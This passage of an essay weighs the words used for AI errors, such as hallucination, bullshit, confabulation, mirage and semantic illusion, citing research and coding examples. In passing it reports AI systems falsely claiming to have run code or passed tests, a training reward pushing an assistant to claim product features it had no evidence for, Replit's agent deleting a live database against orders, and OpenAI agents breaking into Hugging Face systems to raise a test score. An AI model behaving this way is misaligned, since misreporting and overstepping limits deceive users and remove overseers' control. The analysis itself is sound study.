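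David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied to the paper in 2025 with three objections, which the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt summarises in a talk, *Output first*. They accept that models sometimes produce bullshit, but argue that a model trained to be correct is not wholly indifferent to the truth. They also object that "bullshit" is itself a human metaphor, and a doubtful one, because a human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, while a language model may be incapable of caring. Their third objection is that everything a model writes counts as bullshit on the Glasgow account, even an accurate and helpful review of somebody's draft.

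That last objection matters most to programmers. If a word applies equally to `json.load`, which exists, and `json.load_file`, which doesn't, programmers can take it as a reminder to check everything, but they can't use it to find the line they need to change.

Gunkel and Coghlan would judge the output instead of the process behind it. Wyatt builds on this by defining bullshit as an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry that doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This definition avoids claims about what a model cares about, but gives odd results for code. An invented name that leads a search tool such as De-Hallucinator to the right function furthers the programmer's aim, so it isn't bullshit, even though the code containing it doesn't run.

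Another way to avoid attributing attitudes to a model is to attribute them to its makers. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023), by Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, argued that algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress people without concern for truth. This version is more useful than the Glasgow one because anyone can investigate it by asking what the developer rewarded during training. It also means two models with similar error rates could deserve different descriptions.

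### Measuring indifference to truth

For *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. They ask a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its internal belief, *p*. They then record whether the model claims that the statement is true (1) or false (0) when it answers a user. The Bullshit Index is

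BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims.

Suppose that a model gives four functions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of existing:

| What the model claims | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| The first two exist and the others don't | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The last two exist and the others don't | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| The first and last exist and the others don't | 0 | 1 |

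The first row shows sincere claims, and the second shows what systematic lying would look like. Both have a low index because the claims depend on the beliefs, which is not the case in the third row.

Liang and colleagues reserve "bullshit" for claims that disregard the model's own estimate of what is true, so their index doesn't measure accuracy. If a model gives `json.load_file` a high probability of existing and then recommends it, they count this as an honest mistake. This makes their definition testable and much narrower than that of Hicks and colleagues.

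Their main experiment used a simulated shop. An assistant could see product details while the customer saw only prices, and the customer asked for a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. They compared two small Llama models before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

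| What the assistant could see | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's answers to the multiple-choice questions changed much less than its claims to customers, so it had kept most of the information. In one example, a customer wanted an OLED television, but the product details didn't give the screen type for two of the three sets. Before training, the assistant explained this, but afterwards it wrote that those two "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

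This is good evidence that a training reward can make a model's claims diverge from the information it has. It doesn't show that this happens at similar rates in current coding tools, because the models were small and old and the reward was satisfaction with a shopping assistant. The result does fit OpenAI's explanation that rewards during training led o3 to claim falsely that it had run code.

A second set of scenarios, where the assistant gives advice or promotes a product, provides weaker evidence. Liang and colleagues report indexes of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but they kept only the scenarios in which the assistant had been told about a drawback. An honest model would believe in the drawback and disclose it every time. With almost no variation in beliefs or claims, the correlation is close to meaningless, so a high index is little evidence of indifference. The printed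 correlations also don't match the formula. A correlation of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52, not 0.952. All the values would fit if somebody had misplaced a decimal point and the correlation was −0.048.

The researchers also asked people to identify four forms of bullshit in the answers, such as empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements. Agreement between the raters was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who call a model's output "bullshit" in everyday speech may therefore often disagree about where the word applies.

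### Confabulation and the clinic

"Confabulation" is a clinical word for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Andrew Smith, Felix Greaves and Trishan Panch argued for it in a 2023 article, *Hallucination or Confabulation?* They objected to "hallucination" because language models have no senses. Confabulation involves reconstructing information wrongly, which is closer to what a model does when it produces a likely but incorrect name.

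In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed confabulation as one of 12 risks in its profile of generative AI. It defined the term as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and gave "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for it. The definition leaves out memory, the feature that made the clinical term more precise. A false explanation of `sorted` is therefore a confabulation under this definition whether the model lacked the right information or had it and didn't use it.

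NIST also noted a complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphise the technology. "Confabulation" is open to the same complaint, since it describes what people do, often after brain damage. Hicks and colleagues add that the word suggests something exceptional happens only when the output is false, as if the model normally remembered and occasionally filled a gap. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" as mental metaphors that don't give a better understanding of chatbots' factual errors.

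That is too sweeping for at least one kind of error. When o3 described a Python check after the system had discarded the model's reasoning, it gave a false account of its own past where the record was missing, which is close to what clinicians mean by confabulation. An invented function resembles confabulation less, because the model may never have had the information.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023 that "hallucination" is inaccurate for AI errors and also stigmatising, because it links a symptom that many psychiatric patients live with to a defective product. Neither a better technical definition nor a switch to "confabulation" would remove the stigma, since confabulation is also a symptom of conditions such as dementia and alcohol-related memory disorders. Fewer people know that word, so the stigma may be smaller, but anyone who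 accepts the objection should prefer a term from outside medicine.

### Fabrication and mirage

"Fabrication", one proposed replacement, has some support among researchers. In a 2024 survey by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 40.46% of respondents preferred it.

"Fabricate" can simply mean to make, and in that sense a model fabricates every line it writes, including the correct ones. It can also mean to make something up, and in science, fabricating data is a form of misconduct. A reader who knows that usage may take "the model fabricated a test result" as an accusation of fraud, which again raises the question of intent that made "lying" a difficult term to use.

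Anna Mills and Nate Angell proposed "mirage" in *Are We Tripping?* (2025). A mirage is a real optical effect that a traveller may mistake for water. The air that produces it has no mind and isn't malfunctioning. Similarly, the model produces text as it always does, and the mistake occurs when a person treats plausible text as information. "Mirage" is the least anthropomorphic of the proposed metaphors. It also explains why an error can persuade many people at once, since many people can see the same mirage, while a hallucination is private.

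The mirage metaphor misplaces responsibility. Mirages occur naturally, but companies design coding tools, choose what to reward in training and decide whether to check the output. The metaphor also assumes that a person misreads what they see, but an agent can write a wrong package name, install the package and continue working without anyone misreading anything.

### Keeping "hallucination" and dividing it

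Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took a different approach in October 2026. They kept "hallucination" as the general term, limited it to confident errors, and divided it in two. If a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again in other words, with different instructions, and with different settings for randomness. None of the new versions may add a hint. The question then gets one of three labels:

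- It is a semantic illusion if the model gives the correct answer at least once.
- It is a confabulation if every answer is wrong and the model never expresses uncertainty.
- It counts as expressed uncertainty, which isn't a hallucination, if no answer is correct but the model expresses doubt at least once.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", failing to use their knowledge that it was Noah's ark.

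The practical idea is that rewording a request may fix a semantic illusion, whereas fixing a confabulation probably requires information from outside the model. Kim and colleagues tested this on trivia and other short factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using up to 30 paraphrases of each question. The labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. At that point, 62% of the questions a model had got wrong were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty.

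They then evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original question, not the paraphrases. Among the methods that rely on uncertainty estimates, the average correction rate for detected errors was 29.5% for semantic illusions and 3.9% for confabulations. Methods that used outside knowledge did better on confabulations but still corrected only about 20% of them.

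The difference in correction rates held for both models, but its meaning is less clear because the labels divide a continuous scale. Models hardly had secure knowledge of the answer in a typical semantic illusion, since the median share of paraphrases that produced a correct answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A question that a model answers correctly one time in seven may just be easier than one it never answers correctly, and errors on easier questions are probably easier to correct.

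A model can also answer correctly by luck. If each guess has an independent 5% chance of being right, the model has about a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. One correct answer is enough to classify a question as a "semantic illusion", so a larger test can make a model appear to know something it doesn't. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more paraphrases can only move questions out of the confabulation category. They also checked that the paraphrases gave away no information, but this doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

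The third label is more problematic. With one added instruction inviting the model to write "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. This is useful because it suggests that a simple instruction can expose many confident errors. But the label applies to the question rather than to the answer the user saw. A model could give a confident wrong answer to the original question, express doubt under the added instruction, and so have its original error removed from the hallucination count.

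This weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that existing methods detect expressed uncertainty better than hallucinations. Some of the answers behind that result may have been confident errors in the form the method received, so flagging them would have been correct. The division between semantic illusion and confabulation is useful for deciding what to try first, but the claim that they are two separate kinds of error needs better evidence.

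The paper makes a stronger case that researchers disagree about what they are measuring. Of 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident error. Among 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so.

### Three coding errors under six words

Each word encourages a different response from a programmer who takes it seriously:

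| Word | Cause it implies | Who seems to be to blame | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A passing fault in perception | Nobody, or the model | Ask again |
| Bullshit | Indifference to the truth | The developer, or whoever passes the output on | Check everything and change what training rewards |
| Confabulation | A gap in memory or knowledge | Nobody | Supply the missing information |
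| Fabrication | Somebody or something made it up | The maker, with a hint of fraud | Look for a source and discard the claim if there is none |
| Mirage | A reader mistook plausible text for information | Partly the reader | Teach users to check |
| Semantic illusion | The model failed to use information it had | Nobody, or the model | Reword the request |

Suppose a model recommends a nonexistent package called `securehashlib`. "Fabrication" fits because the model made up the name, and "confabulation" also fits if the model had never learned which package does the job. "Hallucination" implies that asking again could help, but the model may repeat the name. "Mirage" conveys how real the name looks, but a mirage can't become real, whereas an attacker can publish a real package under that name.

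Whether "bullshit" fits depends on how the model responds when somebody asks it directly about a package name it invented. Most of the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could usually recognise such names. By the standard of Liang and colleagues, recommending a name that the model would itself classify as invalid is closer to bullshit than to an honest mistake. It also resembles a semantic illusion, because the model gives the right information when asked a different question. But if rewording the question produces another package name, the programmer has to check that name too.

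Suppose a user wants the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 inclusive and the model writes `sum(range(1, 10))`, which has the wrong upper bound. "Fabrication" is the wrong word because nothing is made up. "Confabulation" is probably wrong too, because many tutorials explain that `range` leaves out its last number. "Semantic illusion" fits best, since a model can probably explain this rule correctly and still misapply it.

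Even so, the test by Kim and colleagues is hard to apply when a user asks for the numbers "up to 10". Rewording this as "from 1 to 10 inclusive" adds information, which their paraphrases must not do. A correct answer to the reworded request would show that the original was ambiguous, not that the model had failed to use what it knew.

"Error" is enough, and the other words add little. "Hallucination" and "bullshit" both make an ordinary mistake sound like a special property of AI, though careful programmers make it too. "Mirage" fits in that the line of code looks correct, but so do most bugs that get past a reviewer.

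The case for "bullshit" is strongest when an agent falsely claims that tests passed. On OverclaimBench, how much an agent had read made little difference to how often it claimed to have done a complete review, as one would expect if it were indifferent to the truth.

"Confabulation" fits a coding agent's false report that "all tests pass" only if the record of the tests is missing from the model's input, because otherwise the agent has no gap to fill. "Semantic illusion" may apply if the agent lists each test's result accurately when asked. "Fabrication" suits a made-up test log better than a careless "all tests pass". "Hallucination" wrongly suggests that the model perceived tests that never ran. "Mirage" is the worst choice, because a user who believes the report has understood it correctly.

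A developer can check for indifference without deciding what the agent intended. Suppose an agent finishes 100 jobs in which the tests passed and 100 in which they failed, and reports success in 95 of each. Its reports carry no information about the tests, and the developer should replace them with the test program's own output. If it instead reports success in 95 of the first group and 20 of the second, the reports carry some information, but the agent still reports one in five failures to the user as a success.

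## Proposals to stop using human words, and whether wording matters

"Bullshit", "confabulation" and most of the other proposed replacements for "hallucination" are human words too. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie, a computing researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, want people to stop using human words for software altogether. They believe such words make people trust a program too much and forget who is responsible for it, and they have helped test that belief.

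### Describing what a system is for

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object even to saying that an AI system makes mistakes or makes up facts. They argue that human words oversell a product and make the software seem to be in charge, which hides the people who build, sell and use it.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this complaint in 1976, when he criticised colleagues for "wishful mnemonics", or hopeful names for parts of their programs. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody still believed that it understood something. The same substitution works on coding tools. If an agent displayed "G0034" instead of "Verifying" while it worked, the user would have to open the log to find out whether any test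 had run.

A meaningless name is no use in an error report, however, so Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system for. They would call a model "good for" drafting code rather than "good at" it, because "good at" suggests a skill. In a June newsletter, Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, added that writers should assign actions to people and avoid grand metaphors about thinking. They sorted human words into categories and suggested substitutes:

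| Category | Human wording | Their substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | "hallucination", "goal", "model mistakes" | "undesirable output", "success condition", "model errors" |
| Emotion | ChatGPT "struggles" | None, since they hold that computers have no emotions to describe |
| Communication | "prompt", "answer", "chatbot" | "text input", "output", "conversation simulator" |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
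| Human roles | "tutor", "co-creator" | A description of the tool and its function |
| Names | "Claude" | "Anthropic's conversation simulator" |

They admit that the substitutes can be long and clumsy, but think it useful if the effort makes people consider what the software does.

### An error report without human words

Suppose a programmer files this report about a coding agent:

> I asked the agent to load the settings file and run the tests. It hallucinated a function, `json.load_file`, and told me that all the tests had passed. When I objected, it admitted that it had forgotten to run them.

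Following Bender and Inie's list closely, the programmer might write this instead:

> I used the tool to write code that loads the settings file, and to run the tests. The output was undesirable. It included a call to `json.load_file` and a sentence stating that all the tests had passed. After I entered an objection, the output included a sentence about forgetting to run them.

The second version describes the tests better. "Admitted that it had forgotten" presents a generated excuse as the cause of the fault, the same mistake as believing that Replit's agent panicked. The second version presents the excuse only as a sentence in the output, so a developer who reads it will still want to see the log.

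"Undesirable output" is a worse description of the function, because it doesn't convey that `json.load_file` does not exist. A working function with the ugly name `ld_stngs2` would also be undesirable, but the programmer would only need to rename it. The term is even broader than Tian and colleagues' definition of hallucination, which requires the code to misbehave or miss the requirements.

Some false output is also what the user wanted. The person who asked a model for a curl bug report and told it to "make it sound alarming" presumably got what they wanted.

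Bender and Inie chose a vague term on purpose. They argue that a model produces all its text in the same way, so the difference between desirable and undesirable output exists only for the people who interpret it. One process does produce both, but Spracklen and colleagues found that models can often detect nonexistent package names they have generated, so models sometimes have information that would separate the two. More importantly, a missing function is missing whether or not anybody interprets the code, and Python stops with an error at the nonexistent `json.load_file` even on an unattended server.

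A third version keeps to their principles better than their own substitute does:

> The code calls `json.load_file`, which Python's `json` module does not have. According to the output, all the tests passed, but the log contains no test run.

This version is shorter than the original and uses no words that describe a mind. It works because it describes each fault separately, which no single replacement for "hallucination" could have done.

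Bender and Inie's rule about agency is hard to apply to coding agents. "The students used ChatGPT" works when the students got roughly what they asked for. But Jason Lemkin had ordered Replit's agent to change nothing, so "Lemkin used the agent to delete the database" would be false. "Replit let the agent run delete commands on a live database" is true and identifies a responsible company, but the writer still needs a name for the thing that ran the commands. Bender and Inie suggest replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because its acronym sounds disgusting. The phrase is therefore as loaded as the marketing language they dislike, and "unverified" is inaccurate once somebody has verified the system.

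### A request to the AP Stylebook

Many newsrooms follow the *AP Stylebook*, the style guide of the American news agency Associated Press (AP). In August 2026, a user of the social network Bluesky asked AP to ban "hallucinate" from news about AI errors. The user called the word inaccurate and "industry-friendly", according to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026). AP did not agree to a ban but seemed open to discussing the word and perhaps revisiting it later.

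The request used the term "AI fabrications" for the errors, which would have replaced a word that suggests illness with one that can suggest fraud.

A month later AP warned journalists more broadly that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026). AP said reporters should instead explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. The quoted sentence does not mention "hallucinate", though a reporter might infer that a system that can't feel or understand can't hallucinate either.

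For stories about coding tools, AP's advice on what to write is more useful than its list of verbs to avoid. A reporter following it could describe Churilov's study without "hallucinate" or a substitute for it: "Five language models recommended the same 104 software packages that do not exist, and a criminal who registers one of those names could infect the computer of anyone who installs the package." The reporter would only have to add the names of the models' developers.

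Human terms for AI persist even in AP stories. In July, NPR ran an AP story about OpenAI's agents under the title *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review columnist Anika Collier Navaroli objected to "going rogue" by describing a young relative who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment, she argued, only that the child was good at spotting patterns and highly motivated. But her comparison also explains a program by likening it to a motivated person.

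### What happened when researchers changed the words

Critics of human words agree that the words affect readers but disagree about how. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that people will rely on AI too much and lose sight of the developers' part in what it does. Davis (2026), writing for the newspaper trade in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, worries that human terms exaggerate the threat from AI. Both effects could occur in the same reader, who might accept a tool's code without checking it and also fear that the tool will take over the world. But an editor choosing a word needs to know whether either effect is real.

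The most direct experiment comes from a team that included both Bender and Inie. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 products, such as a tutoring app and a legal adviser, and wrote two short pitches for each. One pitch used human-like words and the other avoided them. The human-like words were of four kinds:

- words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide"
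- words for independent action, such as "monitor" and "choose"
- biological metaphors, such as "neurons"
- words for communication, such as "tell"

The researchers paired similar products and showed all eight pairs to 954 people. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had the human-like pitch and the other had the plain one. People picked the product they would trust more for their own use, or the one they thought would give its users better results. Some answered both questions.

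If human words increase trust, people should have picked the product with the human-like pitch more than half the time. For their own use, they picked it in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51.0%), which is not statistically significantly different from half (p = 0.14). On the question about results for users, the figure was 50.9%. With this many choices, chance could plausibly move either figure by about 1.4 percentage points, so a large average effect on these choices is very unlikely, but a small one is possible.

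Preferences differed between some products. For recommendation systems and for personal assistants, people chose the human-like pitch about 56% of the time when they thought about their own use. Each result had a p-value of 0.004, which remained significant after a standard correction for testing eight pairs. For drones, people preferred the plain pitch in the first of the team's two studies, choosing it 57% of the time, but had no clear preference in the second. People who knew more about computers did not respond differently from those who knew less (p = 0.51), which is the closest the experiment came to comparing programmers with other people.

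The experiment tested advertising for products that did not exist, and none of the pitches described an error. People read fewer than 80 words about each product and had to choose one. Some commented that they distrusted both and had picked the lesser evil. The experiment can't show how a year of using a coding tool and reading about its "hallucinations" affects someone.

In their January essay, Bender and Inie nonetheless wrote that human-like language promotes "misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". They cited other research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". Both findings could be correct, since a label might make software seem more competent without changing which product people trust. But their claim about trust is stronger than their own experiment justifies.

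### Warnings, examples and apologies

Most newer studies have not varied the name of the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes a table of earlier experiments on how people deal with wrong advice from AI. In one, researchers described an AI system's typical failures and measured how often people detected its errors. Another involved medical students who used ChatGPT for diagnosis, and the standard warning that it can make mistakes. Such experiments are useful to designers of coding tools, but they test the effect of telling people about failures, not the effect of the word used for them.

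*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey on how encountering hallucinations had affected people's trust in language models. Of those who answered, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had apparently not known about such errors until they saw the example in the survey. One wrote that every answer they had ever received from AI now made them feel insecure. A single example may therefore affect some people more than any choice of word, although the survey relied on self-reports and did not measure later behavior.

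*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) is closer to a test of wording, although the words came from the chatbot. It compared routine, sympathetic and explanatory apologies for errors. People who read them still distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company as possible culprits. This is modest evidence against the fear that people forget who made a program when it acts human. But the paper also cites earlier work in which robots that accepted blame kept people's trust better than robots that blamed something else, so the wording of an apology can matter.

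One person in that study said that inventing an article was different from mixing up a time zone. Many programmers would also distinguish an invented package from a wrong loop bound, but the term "undesirable output" doesn't separate the two.

None of these studies compared "hallucination" with another name for the same error, and none examined programmers at work. Researchers could do both fairly easily by showing programmers the same failed call to `json.load_file`, describing it to one group as a hallucination and to another as a call to a nonexistent function, and recording what they did next. About 350 programmers in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference if 40% of the first group and 30% of the second asked the tool again. Until somebody runs this experiment, the claim that the word "hallucination" leads programmers to ask again is a plausible guess.

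Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, found that human words for models are widespread in research abstracts and becoming more common, though counting the words can't establish whether they misled anyone. They also cite evidence that seeing computers as human-like affects experts as well as novices, but that study dates from 1999, long before today's language models.

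There is also a theoretical reason to expect that changing the vocabulary would have little effect. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues that until recently only living beings could hold a fluent, responsive conversation, so human brains treat fluent conversation as a sign of a mind. Knowing that a chatbot has no mind does not stop this reaction. Freire and colleagues call a similar effect "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Macrine predicts that people's reactions will depend on how a system behaves, not on what they believe about it, and concludes that developers should change the interface instead of trying to educate users.

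No experiment supports this hypothesis, but it suggests that a coding tool that displayed "0 tests run" beside the model's summary would probably protect more users than a newspaper that stopped printing "hallucinate". Bender and Inie would partly agree, since they also criticise companies for designing chatbots that use "I" and "me".

### "Civilizations" of agents

The argument about human words reached a much larger audience at the end of August 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a plain-English account of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Patel called the groups the agents worked in "civilizations", and kept the word in the title of the video version, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026). He also described agents as feeling time pass, becoming "giddy with excitement", making assumptions and dying.

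Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called Dwarkesh Patel's account "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprinted the core of Seth's argument. Seth agreed that the agents had done bad things unexpectedly. But he argued that describing the agents in human terms distracts people from OpenAI's poor containment and testing, may lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

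Colleagues at the same AI company also disagreed about describing AI in human terms. Hurley (2026) reported in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Google DeepMind wanted AI safety researchers to stop using words such as "suicide" for an agent's shutdown. Henry Shevlin, also a philosopher there, warned that too little anthropomorphism is dangerous too, because people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman insisted that the technology is a tool, while a researcher known online as Roon thought that imagining "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future.

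Seth objected to all of Patel's human words together, but the words differ in what they imply. "Giddy" and "felt" imply experience. Seth argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, and if he is right, those words are false. "Died" is a metaphor, and "stopped running" describes the same event literally. "Discovered" and "assumed" don't obviously require experience. If an agent finds a file and then behaves as if the file were complete, "assumed" describes that behavior quite well, at least by McCarthy's standard for ascribing beliefs to machines.

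Seth's own explanation was that agents do what their code tells them to do, as water finds its way down a slope. Like explaining what Dijkstra's stone does by what it wants, this fits any result, so it doesn't help predict whether an agent will stop at an obstacle or look for a way round it. It is also misleading about the technology, because the agents acquired their behaviour in training and nobody wrote it out as instructions.

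The best argument for Patel's side is that expecting AI agents to act like people makes their behaviour easier to predict. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) pointed out that the agents divided work between planners and workers, helped the group at their own expense, and sometimes argued or refused to cooperate. Somebody who expects the agents to act broadly like people, because they learned from text by people, will find this less surprising than somebody who thinks of them as ordinary computer programs and needs a new explanation for each behaviour. Goedecke does not claim that the agents are conscious. The argument extends Dennett's intentional stance from a chess computer to a group of agents.

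Goedecke's argument relies partly on hindsight. Goedecke counts both cooperation and refusal to cooperate as successes for the human comparison, but people do both, so almost any result would have fit. A fairer test would ask each side to predict, before an experiment, how many agents will cooperate and what would make them stop. The argument is stronger against people who doubted that agents could coordinate at all. It also supports only some of Patel's wording. Saying "the agents wanted a higher score" helps readers predict that the agents will keep trying after a failure, but "giddy with excitement" is of very little use for prediction.

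Goedecke also rejects the claim that human words excuse the company. If overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had broken into Hugging Face, people would blame OpenAI without first having to deny that interns have minds. The argument is logically correct, but Seth was concerned about attention, and companies do sometimes escape blame by pointing to a rogue employee. An experiment could also test whether readers of a story about "civilizations" think less about OpenAI's security than readers of a drier account.

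Cheung takes a middle position in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, recommending that people use human words weakly, to predict what an agent will do, and not strongly, as if the agent were human in every respect. The strong use can make people complacent as well as alarmed. Someone might assume that an agent won't go to such lengths over a silly test because no person would, and in this incident they would have been wrong.

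Bender and Inie suggest replacing "goal" with "success condition", but that term could refer to either what OpenAI wanted or what the agents pursued. The incident happened because the two were different. OpenAI set a security test to learn whether its models could pass it, while the agents acted to raise the score by any means they could find. A writer who avoids "wanted" can still report this difference by stating what the test was supposed to measure and what the agents did to score well on it.
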